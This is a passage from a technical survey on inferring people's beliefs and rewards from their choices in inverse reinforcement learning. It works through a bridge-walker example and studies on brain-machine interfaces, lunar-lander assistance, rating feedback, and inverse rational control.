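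A firm plausibly understands nearby markets better, but this is still an assumption. Suppose the walker believes the sign when it reads "closed" but thinks it is right only 80% of the time when it reads "open". Her log-odds in front of an open bridge are then 1.6. The learner infers u = 1.6 instead of 2, and therefore infers that she gives the other bridges a 62.5% chance of being open instead of 50%. A fairly small error in one anchor has distorted the learner's estimates of both her reward and her beliefs everywhere else.

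I think a change in the noise scale is a more serious worry, because people may well choose more consistently when a choice is simple. If the walker is half as noisy when there is a sign, her log-odds in front of an open bridge are 4, and the learner infers u = 4. It then infers that she gives the other bridges a 25% chance of being open, so she seems to *underestimate* the one that is open 40% of the time. If the learner has more trusted environments than it needs, it could run the surplus test on those alone. This would reveal some bad anchors, but not a difference in noise that they all share.

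A learner that doesn't trust any of her beliefs to be exactly right might still assume a limit on how far off they are. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) describes work from 2024 that assumes people's beliefs differ from the actual probabilities and constructs confidence sets for quantities that the data can only narrow to a range. For the repaired bridge, if each of her beliefs is within 10 percentage points of the truth, then q₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6, q₂ is between 0.9 and 1, and u is between 1.67 and 3.33. The learner can then be sure that she wants to be early, but not whether she likes the bridge.

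The answer can depend heavily on the margin. At the bridges that are open on 10% and 40% of evenings, the learner must still conclude that u = 0 if the margin is 14 points, because the demonstrator makes the same choices at both bridges even though her beliefs about them must differ. With a margin of 15 points, she could believe that both bridges are open on 25% of evenings, so u could be any number.

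## Estimating beliefs and rewards together

The walker's choices at one bridge determine only the product q·u of her belief q and her wish to be early u, so a learner needs other information to estimate each one separately. Researchers have used known goals, records of what really happens, priors and payments, and each causes a different kind of error when it is wrong.

### Known goals and a monkey's cursor

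A brain-machine interface turns recorded brain activity into movements of a device, such as a cursor on a screen. Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, used one to infer what a monkey believed about the device it was controlling. They knew how the device really responded and what the goal of the task was. Because the goal is known, as winning is in the tennis study, the algorithm can attribute any systematic error in the monkey's commands to its beliefs rather than its reward.

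The monkey sees the effect of its commands slightly late, so it has to predict where the cursor is now. Suppose the cursor is level with the target, but the monkey steers upwards as well as across. If it only wants to reach the target, it probably thinks the cursor is lower than it really is. The algorithm uses many such commands to estimate the monkey's model of the device, its running predictions of the cursor's position and the length of the delay.

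Golub and colleagues found that the monkey's model differed from the true one and explained the monkey's neural signals significantly better. Two years later, *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015) reported that such mismatches explained roughly 65% of rhesus monkeys' movement errors.

An error in the assumed goal can distort the inferred beliefs. For example, if a monkey steers gently to save effort but the assumed goal leaves out effort, the algorithm may infer that the monkey thinks the cursor is very responsive.

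### One set of dynamics for the expert and the world

To infer the reward as well, Herman and colleagues developed *simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics* (SERD). It adjusts its estimates of the reward, the believed dynamics and the real dynamics together by gradient ascent, taking small steps that make the record more likely.

Without a further assumption, the recorded transitions contain no information about the expert's beliefs, because the believed dynamics affect only the predicted choices and the real dynamics affect only the predicted transitions. Suppose a learner adjusts the walker's q and u directly until the predicted log-odds reach 1. If it starts from q = 0.5 and u = 0.5, it stops at q = 1 and u = 1. If it starts from q = 0.5 and u = 3, it stops at about q = 0.34 and u = 2.98. Both answers fit perfectly and differ only because the starting points differ.

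In their experiments, Herman and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the expert knew the true dynamics, so one set of parameters described both the dynamics and the expert's beliefs about them. The simulated expert crossed terrain taken from a satellite image, where a move succeeded 80% of the time in the open and 30% in forest. The reward depended on the brightness of the image and whether the agent had reached the goal.

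Sharing the parameters helps when the expert knows the terrain. An expert who avoids the forest leaves few records of what happens there, but her detours are evidence that the forest is hard to cross. SERD needed far fewer demonstrations than a standard method that estimated the dynamics first and then the reward. Its estimates also worked better on a second satellite image.

If the expert is mistaken, the shared parameters have to fit both the expert's beliefs and the real world, which differ. For example, the walker is sure that the bridge is open, but it is open on only 10% of evenings. Suppose the learner knows that u = 1 and that the road always gets her home late, and fits a single probability to both her choices and the openings she encounters. Her choices alone would give 100%, and the openings alone would give 10%. The best joint fit is about 13%, which is slightly too high for the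 bridge and far too low for the walker's belief, and data from more evenings does not improve it. If the learner doesn't know u, it can fit both the choices and the openings by setting the probability to 10% and u to 10, which is the same error that assuming correct beliefs produced.

### Learning the beliefs first

Reddy and colleagues let the two sets of dynamics differ and estimated the beliefs first, from training tasks with known rewards. The learner looks for the believed dynamics b that make a person's actions in these tasks most likely:

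minimize −Σᵢ Σ log πᵢ(a|s), the inner sum running over the actions recorded in task i,

subject to Qᵢ(s,a) = E_b[rᵢ(s,a,s') + γVᵢ(s')] for every task i, state s and action a.

Each task has its own reward rᵢ and so its own long-run values Qᵢ, but all the tasks share the same b. The constraint makes actions evidence about beliefs, because without it the learner could choose any Q values that fit the actions and would learn nothing about b. In practice, the algorithm enforces the constraint only approximately, by adding a penalty proportional to the square of each violation. For continuous states, it checks the constraint only on a random sample of states and actions.

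Even though the reward is known here, one task isn't enough to identify a person's beliefs. Reddy and colleagues point out that if she is trying to reach a target, the learner can explain her actions by supposing she believes that every action takes her straight there.

Taken literally, that belief would make a soft-optimal person press every key equally often, so uneven choices rule it out. It is harder to rule out a slightly different belief, that the key she usually presses leads straight to the target and the other keys are less reliable. If she presses "up" in some square, the learner can't tell whether she thinks this moves her one square closer to the target or all the way there.

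They propose two remedies. The first is to watch her pursue several targets. If she presses "up" in the same square for two different targets, she can't believe that it takes her straight to both. The second is a prior towards the real dynamics, which they call the *action intent prior*. It assumes that the effect she expects from a key is one that some available key could really have in that state. The learner then has to estimate only which real action she has in mind when she presses each key.

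We can see how much this prior helps by counting unknowns in their test environment, a seven-by-seven grid with four keys. A person's beliefs there have 9,408 free numbers, and each task supplies at most 147 observed ones. Even all 49 possible targets supply only 7,203. With the action intent prior, the beliefs have 588 free numbers, which four tasks could match. (The count is too pessimistic about the first remedy, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, and this helps the learner when the person is certain what each key does.)

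The simulated users mixed up the keys. Some mixed them up the same way in every square, for example believing that "left" always moved them down, while others mixed them up differently in different squares. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the estimated beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. The action intent prior helped when the confusion was the same everywhere, but its effect varied when the confusion changed from square to square.

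In another simulation, users thought the arrow keys set their velocity, when the keys set their acceleration. The algorithm recovered this belief correctly.

The action intent prior can also exclude the belief a person actually holds. At the bridge, it allows only mixtures of the real outcome probabilities for the bridge and the road, so the chance of getting home early can be at most 10%. It can't represent a walker who is sure the bridge is open. If the learner is given u = 1, it infers the accurate belief of 10% and predicts that she takes the bridge on 52.5% of evenings. She actually takes it on 73.1%, so the error is at least detectable as a poor fit.

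In a second stage, Reddy and colleagues used the estimated beliefs to infer unknown rewards in the grid. They judged each inferred reward by how much true reward an agent would earn by optimising it. A standard method that assumed the user's beliefs were correct failed. A variant of SERD that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than random but much worse than the two-stage method, whose estimated beliefs led to accurate rewards. The two-stage method had more information, because it also used data on the same user pursuing known goals. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that leaving the rewards unknown usually made it too hard to learn the right beliefs.

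An error about the training reward carries over into the second stage. Suppose the walker has q = 0.5 and also likes the bridge by c = 0.5, which the learner doesn't know. In a training task with u = 2, her log-odds are 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, so the learner infers q = 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. In a new task where early arrival is worth 4 to her, her log-odds are 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5, and the learner estimates that value as 2.5 / 0.75 ≈ 3.3.

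### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on people by asking 12 participants to play Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game. The landing pad could be in any of nine places, which gave nine training tasks. Each participant contributed five flights per task, far fewer than the 1,000 available in simulation.

Because it had so little data, the learner drew 100 random versions of the game instead of trying to infer a complete physics. The versions varied in seven settings, such as engine power and game speed, and the learner estimated how much weight to give each one as a description of the player's beliefs. The estimated game ran more slowly than the real one. In a slower game the forces are weaker, and the players' flights would have been closer to optimal.

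The researchers then used the estimate to help people fly the craft. When a player pressed a key, the system computed where she expected the craft to go next and chose the action that would actually bring it closest to that point. This didn't require information about where she wanted to land. Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without, in an order that varied between people to offset the effect of practice.

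With help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also took 84 actions a minute, up from 18.

This is good evidence that the estimate was useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed the game was slow, because nobody can check the estimate against their actual beliefs. A player who knows how fast the craft falls but can't react in time may fly just like one who underestimates the speed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much effort. The difference may not matter for assisting the player, but it matters a good deal if the system has to decide whether to tell the player something about gravity.

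The study also didn't infer the players' rewards. The evidence that this method recovers rewards comes only from simulated users, whose beliefs the researchers chose.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* later tested parts of the idea in simulations that include short-sighted demonstrators as well as ones with false beliefs. A short-sighted agent is more likely to stop at a nearby waypoint than to go on to a distant goal. A learner that attributes every departure from its model to false beliefs could mistake this short-sightedness for a belief that the rest of the journey is dangerous.

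### Ratings by people who misjudge a robot

People can also reveal what they want by rating a robot's behaviour, but their ratings depend on their beliefs too. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, point out that earlier methods assumed the rater understood what the robot could do. Suppose a robot climbs well but looks clumsy, and a person gives low ratings to any route with stairs because she expects it to fall. A method that assumes she knows how well it climbs will attribute her ratings to a dislike of stairs.

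Gong and Zhang infer the parameters of a person's reward and her beliefs about the robot together. They start from a prior over both and update it with her ratings. The exact calculation is too complicated, so they use variational inference, which searches a simpler family of distributions for one close to the exact posterior. They tested the method in simulation and with people whose bias came from the robot's appearance. It recovered the people's true preferences, while earlier approaches could get them completely wrong.

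Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) show in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* that people's feedback can reflect their beliefs about the dynamics as well as what they want, and that standard methods can infer a preference from what is actually a misconception.

In a Bayesian method, ratings can separate belief from reward only where the two affect the ratings differently. If two explanations assign the same probability to every rating, no amount of data changes the odds between them, so those odds depend only on the prior.

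The walker example shows how much the learner's conclusions can depend on its prior. Suppose a learner initially considers every q between 0 and 1 equally likely and gives u an exponential distribution, under which larger values are steadily less likely. It then observes her for so many evenings that it knows the 73.1% exactly. The learner ends up giving a 4% chance that u is above 5 if its prior for u had an average of 2, and a 42% chance if the average was 20. Two learners with these different priors would disagree about whether to send her an expensive taxi, even after seeing the same unlimited record.

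### A prior that the demonstrator is right

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a prior that expresses how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs are. For each recorded step, the learner scores a reward and a set of believed dynamics by

log π(a|s) + w log b(s'|s,a)

and looks for the pair with the highest average score. The first term rewards predicting her action. The second rewards believed dynamics that predict what really happened next, and the weight w says how confident the learner is that she knows the environment. Wei and colleagues say that without such a prior, one can't "disentangle the effect of truly high reward and falsely optimistic dynamics", and that their prior solves this problem "to some extent".

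If the reward can be any function of state and action, any positive w, however small, gives the same answer as assuming that her beliefs are correct. The log-policy reward lets the first term reach its maximum whatever b is, so only the second term distinguishes between beliefs, and it is highest for the b that best matches the recorded transitions.

The size of w matters when the reward can't adjust freely. In the earlier example, the walker has q = 1 and u = 1, and her bridge is open on 10% of evenings. Suppose the learner knows that the walker has no taste for bridges and that u is at most 2. The table gives the highest-scoring values.

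| Weight w on accurate beliefs | Inferred q | Inferred u | Predicted use of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 2 | 72.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 2 | 68.6% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 2 | 57.7% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 55.2% |

The method does not recover her real belief of 1 or real u of 1 at any of these weights. As w shrinks, q rises only towards 0.5, the most accurate belief that can still explain her choices. A learner that assumes less about her accuracy should not infer that she is as accurate as her behaviour allows, but this method does. With w = 0, it would have no basis for choosing among the beliefs from 0.5 to 1.

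Wei and colleagues tested three values of the weight w in a five-by-five gridworld where an expert walked from one corner to the opposite one. The true reward was entirely on the goal square. The learner placed 21% of its total reward weight on the goal with w = 0.001, 43% with w = 0.5, and 41% with w = 10. A method that estimated the dynamics first and then held them fixed placed 36% there.

With the smallest weight, the learner also inferred that the expert expected impossible diagonal moves, usually towards the goal. This is a milder version of Reddy and colleagues' degenerate solution.

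Wei and colleagues mainly wanted to train agents that perform well from limited data. With a strong prior, the dynamics their method estimates are accurate where the expert has been and pessimistic elsewhere, which discourages the trained agent from relying on untested parts of its model. Their algorithms beat the others in six of nine tests on simulated robots. But this pessimism makes the estimated dynamics a poor guide to what the expert believes about places she never visits. She may avoid a place because she expects something bad there, or because she has no reason to go. They leave priors for biased demonstrators to future work.

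### Paying the walker to be early

Instead of assuming something about her beliefs, a learner can change the reward by a known amount. Suppose the walker takes the bridge on 73.1% of evenings, and the learner doesn't know her belief q, her wish to be early u or her liking for the bridge c. Someone now promises her a bonus, worth 1 to her, whenever she gets home early. Her log-odds go from

c + q·u to c + q·(u + 1)

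which is a rise of exactly q. If they rise from 1 to 1.5, so that she takes the bridge on 81.8% of evenings, then q = 0.5.

The answer is the same whether or not she likes bridges, because c cancels. For the same reason, the learner can't use the bonus to tell her liking for the bridge apart from her wish to be early. It still has only the equation c + 0.5u = 1, which fits both a woman who only wants to be early (c = 0, u = 2) and one who only likes the bridge (c = 1, u = 0).

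Paying her a bonus at two bridges that she thinks differ can separate her beliefs from her rewards. When the town repaired the bridge, her log-odds rose from 1 to 2, but each environment added an unknown belief. A bonus in each environment measures that belief. If the bonus raises her log-odds by 0.5 before the repair and by 1 after it, then u = 2 and c = 0. If it raises them by 0.25 and 0.75, then u = 2 and c = 0.5, so she likes the bridge a little and underestimates it both before and after the repair.

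The bonus also keeps the learner from concluding that u = 0 when the walker assumes that every bridge is open half the time. It would raise her log-odds by 0.5 at every bridge, regardless of the bridge's actual reliability. The learner would still be unable to determine u, but it could identify the reason.

Measuring a belief this way takes a fair amount of data. With 100 evenings before the bonus and 100 after it, the standard error of q is about 0.34, which makes the estimate nearly useless. With 1,000 of each, it is 0.11. A larger bonus reduces the number of evenings needed. If the bonus is worth 4, the standard error is 0.13 with only 100 of each.

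The learner also needs a measure of how much the bonus is worth to her. It can get one by offering the same coin just for taking the bridge, whether or not the bridge is open. If a coin for arriving early raises her log-odds by 0.3 and a coin for taking the bridge raises them by 0.6, then q = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The worth of the coin and the noise in her choices scale both numbers by the same factor, so they cancel. Any doubt about whether the payer will pay also cancels, as long as she has the same doubt about both coins.

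This method still needs two assumptions. The coin must be worth the same to her whether the bridge is open or closed, which is Savage's assumption again, and the offer must not change her belief. If someone offers to pay her for getting home early, she might reasonably suspect that it is harder than she thought. Suppose she has c = 0 and u = 2, and a bonus worth 1 lowers her q from 0.5 to 0.4. Her log-odds rise only from 0.5 × 2 = 1 to 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the learner infers q = 0.2.

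### Richer menus and known beliefs

Economic theorists have extended the same idea to an analyst who sees choices from many menus. In Jetlir Duraj's *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018), the options pay different prizes in different states of the world, and the analyst sees how often people choose each option and which state then occurs. People's tastes and beliefs may both vary at random, but a prize has the same utility in every state. Moving a prize from one state to another therefore changes an option's value only through the person's beliefs, so the analyst can identify those beliefs even if they are wrong. Because she also sees the states, she can test whether the beliefs are correct.

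A rich menu can also include a gamble with known odds, which would settle the remaining unknowns in the walker's example. Suppose she is offered a free taxi that gets her home early if a fair coin lands heads and late otherwise. If she has no feelings about taxis, her log-odds of choosing it over the road are 0.5u, whatever she believes about the bridge. If those log-odds are 1, then u = 2 and, using q = 0.5 from the bonus, c = 0. If they are 0.75, then u = 1.5 and c = 0.25. The learner must assume that she believes the announced odds, which is easier to defend for a coin than for a bridge.

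Another approach assumes that the learner already knows the person's beliefs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people who compare recordings of an AI system's behaviour but can't see everything that happened. For each recording, a person considers what might really have happened and averages the value of those possibilities. They tend to prefer the recording with the higher average.

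Let G list how much a person values each possible course of events, and let each row of a matrix B give her beliefs about what happened after she watches one recording. Her comparisons of the recordings then determine B·G up to a constant. Because the learner has B, it can identify exactly which changes to G the comparisons cannot detect. Apart from adding a constant, these are the changes x for which B·x = 0 and which some permitted reward could produce. Lang and colleagues show that in some cases no nonzero x meets both conditions, so the feedback determines G up to a constant, but that in other realistic cases some ambiguity is unavoidable.

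For example, suppose a robot makes deliveries over a bridge or by road, and a camera shows which route it takes but not when it arrives. The evaluator values the bridge at c and early arrival at u, and she thinks that a robot on the bridge arrives early half the time. Her comparisons determine c + 0.5u. The learner can't detect a change that raises u by 2 and lowers c by 1, but it can calculate that changes in this proportion are the only ones it could miss. If some recordings also show a clock, she can compare an early trip over the bridge with a trip by road. This determines c + u, so the learner can now work out both c and u.

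The result depends on having the right B. Suppose c = 0.5 and u = 2, and the evaluator believes the robot arrives early only a quarter of the time. Her log-odds are then 1 without the clock and 2.5 with it. A learner that assumes she believes the robot arrives early half the time infers u = 3 and c = −0.5, and so trains a robot to avoid a bridge that she likes.

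## Acknowledged uncertainty and confident false belief

So far we have described the walker's belief by a single number, the chance q that the bridge is open. But two walkers with different beliefs can both have q = 0.5. One has just moved to town and doesn't know whether the bridge is in use at all, so she thinks it equally likely that the bridge is always open or always closed. The other is sure that it opens at random on half of all days.

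An *uncertain* demonstrator spreads her probability over several possible dynamics, while a *confidently mistaken* one puts nearly all of it on the wrong dynamics. Suppose a bridge is always closed. A newcomer who doesn't know whether it is open is uncertain, and a woman who is sure it is open is confidently mistaken. The newcomer will correct herself after one visit, but the other woman could keep walking to the bridge for weeks.

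### Why a single choice can't separate them

Suppose a demonstrator considers several possible dynamics b₁, b₂ and so on, and gives bₖ the probability wₖ. She makes one choice and has no chance to learn anything before it. The worth V(s') of ending up in each state doesn't depend on which dynamics are true. The long-run value of an action is then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₖ wₖ Σ_s' bₖ(s'|s,a) V(s')

Adding up over the dynamics first gives

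Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' b̄(s'|s,a) V(s'), where b̄(s'|s,a) = Σₖ wₖ bₖ(s'|s,a)

Only the average b̄ is left. Someone who is certain of b̄ has the same Q values, and therefore the same policy, so watching thousands of newcomers make their first choice would not help the learner distinguish uncertainty from certainty.

The proof holds only if she makes a single choice. If she will choose again, V(s') depends on what she has learned by then. Even without learning, the two women can disagree about the probability of events that involve several evenings. For example, the newcomer thinks there is a 50% chance that the bridge will be open both tonight and tomorrow, while the other woman thinks the chance is 25%.

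The proof also assumes that people care only about expected value. Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds and the same expected value, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961. Such a person might avoid the bridge as a newcomer but use it once she was sure the probability was 50%.

### One closed evening

In this example, a walker gets a reward of 2 if she takes the bridge and it is open, −1 if it is closed and she has to turn back, and 0 if she takes the road. Neither woman expects to make the trip again. Both expect a reward of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from the bridge, so both take it with probability 62.2%.

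Suppose both walkers find the bridge closed and then unexpectedly have to make the trip again. The uncertain walker now knows that the bridge is always closed, so her estimate drops to 0. She expects −1 from the bridge and takes it with probability 26.9%. The certain walker thinks she was unlucky, so she keeps her estimate of 0.5 and still takes the bridge with probability 62.2%.

They also differ in what they would give for a record of past openings. Suppose they choose optimally and have to commit to one route for all their trips. With the record, the uncertain walker takes the bridge if it is always open and the road if it is always closed, which brings her 1 per trip on average. Without it she gets 0.5, so the record is worth 0.5 per trip. The certain walker would ignore it, because it can't change what she expects from any future evening. (If the uncertain walker can change routes after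 her first trip, the record saves her 0.5 only once, because her own visit to the bridge would teach her the same thing.)

A look at *tonight's* bridge from a nearby hill, by contrast, is worth 0.5 to both women, since each would otherwise risk a wasted walk. Looking therefore shows that a woman is unsure what will happen tonight, but not whether she is unsure about the dynamics.

Few people are completely certain. Suppose a walker is 99% sure that the bridge opens at random on half of all days, and gives a 1% chance that it is always closed. Each closed evening doubles the odds in favour of "always closed". The bridge is worth taking if its chance of being open is above one in three. After five closed evenings she puts that chance at 38%, so an optimal walker still goes. After six she puts it at 30% and switches to the road. The amount of contrary evidence needed to change her behaviour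 thus measures her confidence. If she gave "always closed" a probability of exactly zero, no number of closed evenings would make her switch, and she would resemble the walker who assumes that every bridge is open half the time.

Observing how people's choices change as they learn can also help to separate their beliefs from their rewards. Suppose the learner watches newcomers with the same rewards and the same initial doubts at two bridges, one always open and one always closed. On the first evening, their log-odds of taking the bridge are 0.5 at both. After one visit, the log-odds are 2 at the open bridge and −1 at the closed one. If the newcomers now know whether their bridge is open, these log-odds show that an open bridge is worth 2 to them and a closed one −1. The first evening's choices then imply that they initially gave the bridge a probability of q = 0.5 of being open. However,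 the learner has to assume that a single visit is enough to make them certain.

### Planning with a belief state

A model of an uncertain demonstrator has to represent what she knows as well as where she is. The standard tool is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which the agent gets observations that depend on the state of the world but doesn't see the full state. Her *belief state* w is the list of probabilities she gives to the possible conditions of the world. After each observation, she updates w by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each condition by the chance of seeing that observation under it, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

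She then plans as though w were part of her state. Leaving out her location, the soft-optimal equations become

Q(w,a) = r(w,a) + γ E[V(w')]

V(w) = log Σₐ exp Q(w,a)

Here r(w,a) is the reward she expects given w, and w' is the belief state she will have after her next observation.

The term E[V(w')] includes the benefit of learning. On the walker's last evening, plotting V against w, the probability she assigns to the bridge always being open, gives a curve that bends upwards. In this example, her future belief is equally likely to be above or below her present one. Because of the curve's shape, the average of V over the two possible future beliefs is higher than V at her present belief.

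Suppose the uncertain walker knows she has two evenings, with γ = 1. If she takes the road tonight, she learns nothing, and tomorrow is worth V(0.5) = 0.97. If she takes the bridge, she will know the truth tomorrow. Tomorrow is then worth either V(1) = 2.13 or V(0) = 0.31, which average 1.22. This adds 0.25 to the value of taking the bridge tonight, so she takes it with probability 67.8%. The certain walker's belief will be the same tomorrow whatever she sees, so the bridge gains no extra value and she takes it with probability 62.2%. The chance to learn therefore makes the two walkers' choice probabilities differ even on the first evening.

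A demonstrator can show doubt by going to look at the bridge, asking a neighbour, hedging by keeping her plans open, or changing course after seeing evidence. Hedging is weak evidence of uncertainty about the dynamics, because someone who is sure the bridge is open half the time would also hedge. Asking how often the bridge is open, or avoiding it after one closure, is better evidence.

None of this rules out the log-policy reward. If the reward can depend on what she has seen, it can include a liking for the bridge that lasts only until she first finds it closed. The learner can exclude such a reward by requiring each evening's reward to depend only on what happens that evening.

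### Curiosity recorded as a taste for detours

A learner that leaves out uncertainty has to explain exploration in some other way. Suppose an optimal walker has ten evenings and thinks there is a 10% chance that the bridge is always open and a 90% chance that it is always closed. Tonight's trip is worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7 on average. But if the bridge turns out to be open, she gains 2 on each of the nine remaining evenings, which adds 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 to the expected value, so she tries it.

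If a learner assumes that she is certain of a 10% chance each evening, it will infer that she likes the bridge by at least 0.7, the expected loss she accepts. When she finds the bridge closed and never returns, the learner has to conclude that she stopped liking it overnight.

Now suppose that she gives even odds to "always open" and "always closed", and that going over the hill to look at the bridge reduces her reward by 0.2. Going over the hill brings her 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for heading straight to the bridge. If a learner assumes she already knows whether the bridge is open, the detour seems to have no purpose, so the learner infers that she values the hill itself at 0.2 or more. An assistant given this reward might lead her over the hill every evening, even when it could tell her that the bridge is open.

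Risk aversion can make the opposite mistake likely. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Suppose 2 and −1 are sums of money, and that losing 1 hurts a risk-averse walker as much as winning 2 pleases her. The table compares her with three women who value the money at face value. The two columns before the last assume optimal choices on a single trip.

| Walker | Takes the bridge at first | Worth of seeing tonight's bridge | Worth of the record | Takes the bridge after one closure |
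|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain: always open or always closed | 62.2% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 26.9% |
| Sure of 50% | 62.2% | 0.5 | 0 | 62.2% |
| Sure of 50%, risk-averse | 50% | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Sure of one in three | 50% | 0.67 | 0 | 50% |

The risk-averse walker would give up the most to check whether the bridge is open tonight, so a learner that measured uncertainty by the walkers' willingness to check would rank her as the least certain of the four. If the learner saw only her choice of route, it would mistake her for a woman who thinks the bridge opens one day in three.

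She could even seem to learn from evidence. Suppose she is sure of the 50%, and her family forgives one late arrival a week but not two. A second closed bridge that week then gives her a reward of −5. After one closure she expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5 from the bridge and mostly takes the road, though her belief hasn't changed. The record of past openings avoids this confusion because it gives her evidence without making her late.

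### Restaurants, temptation and human judgement

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for a person's uncertainty and false beliefs. Its model of a person includes her utilities, her initial probabilities for facts such as whether a shop is open, and the noise in her choices. She updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule. She may also discount the future hyperbolically, which makes a nearby pleasure hard to resist. The paper calls such people Sophisticated if they foresee this weakness and Naive if they don't. The learner starts with uniform priors over all these quantities and infers them together from the person's path.

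In one of their examples, someone walks to a vegetarian café in a small town by a longer route than necessary. The short route passes a doughnut shop, and the long one passes a noodle shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles, thought the shop was open, and settled for the café when she found it closed. The learner keeps both explanations, along with the possibility that her choices are very noisy, and infers how they constrain her utilities. If she strongly believed that the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, but if she didn't believe it, her path gives no information about how much she likes them.

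Evans and colleagues checked these inferences by asking people to explain the same paths. In the experiment that tested false beliefs, 31 people wrote explanations for a path that ended at the doughnut shop and 40 for the path past the noodle shop. The researchers sorted these explanations into categories and compared them with the model's. For both paths, the three most plausible explanations were the same for people and the model, and false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation in both sets of explanations. In another experiment, 120 people favoured temptation as the explanation. They knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had seen her choose the café before.

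A third experiment, which concerned temptation rather than belief, showed 50 people someone who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that she really preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so their answers are compatible with an even split.

The comparison shows that people find the model's explanations natural, but it can't show that the explanations are correct, because nobody knew what an actual walker wanted or believed, and people could share the model's errors. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a standard other than human judgement.

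Their model also shows that a walker's path may be weak evidence of how confident she is. They count her as falsely believing that the noodle shop is open if she gives this a probability above 85%. A walker at 86% and one at 100% would usually take the same route, see the closed door and turn away. They would act differently if phoning the shop took almost no effort, because only the walker at 86% has a reason to call.

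Treating people as perfect users of Bayes' rule also introduces errors. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who keeps forgetting her passwords and has to reset them. A POMDP doesn't easily capture this, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others. A learner that uses one might infer that she intends to reset her passwords repeatedly.

### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with animals, which often perform tasks worse than they could. Inverse rational control assumes that an animal acts optimally according to its own model of the task, which may be wrong, and estimates the model and rewards that best explain its actions. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applied this method to foraging, where an animal has to remember past rewards. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater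 and Pitkow, 2019) extended it to continuous movement, and a 2020 paper with the same title by Kwon, Schrater and colleagues developed it further.

In the virtual reality test task, a "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground, and the agent has to travel to where it was and stop there. The agent can judge its speed from the moving texture of the ground but has no landmarks, so it gradually becomes less sure of its position.

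Kwon and colleagues write φ for the true parameters of the task and θ for the ones in the agent's head, such as how far it thinks a push on the controls moves it. The method has two stages:

1. A neural network learns to play the task well for every θ in some range. It receives θ and a belief state as inputs, and its output is the best action for an agent with that θ and that belief.
2. The learner searches for the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely. It can't see what the agent saw, so it generates plausible observations, works out the beliefs they would have produced, and adjusts θ in small steps.

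This agent's belief state includes how uncertain it is about its position, but it treats the parameters θ as certain. If it overestimates how far each push moves it, it will stop short of every firefly and never identify the cause. Daptardar and colleagues suggest having the agent track the parameters as hidden quantities too, which would let it represent uncertainty about its own model, but they leave this to later work.

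They also acknowledge that inferring both rewards and dynamics is "in general, an ill-posed problem", and solve it by limiting the form that each can take. The simplest version of their task, in which the agent moves along a line and gets no observations, illustrates the difficulty. The variance of the agent's position estimate grows by the same amount at every step, so after nine steps the standard deviation is three times what it was after one. An agent may give up on distant fireflies because it thinks its movements are very noisy and expects to miss, or because it finds moving tiresome.

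In Daptardar and colleagues' tests on simulated agents, the estimates almost always matched the true values to within their 95% confidence intervals in the simple task, and the inferred beliefs closely followed the real ones in the full task. However, they describe varying only control strength and noise, so these tests did not require the method to distinguish beliefs from rewards. Kwon and colleagues recovered their agents' parameters accurately from 500 fireflies. The agents in both studies belonged to the family of models that the learner was searching. Daptardar and colleagues warn that with real data, a good fit wouldn't prove that a model in that family describes the animal correctly.

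In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) combined the approach with recordings of neural activity. If the inferred beliefs are real, something in the brain should track them. According to a seminar abstract by Pitkow, one of the researchers, they tested this on an artificial neural network trained to forage and found the activity that carried out the inferred "thoughts". This check is useful because it doesn't rely on behaviour alone, but activity that tracks a belief about where food is may track expected reward just as well, unless the two vary separately.

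Work on people is also difficult because one movement can serve two purposes, such as approaching a target and getting a better view of it. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) report in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* that their method can still separate how unsure a person is about what she perceives from how much she wants to avoid each action. They tested it on two classic control problems and two tasks performed by people.

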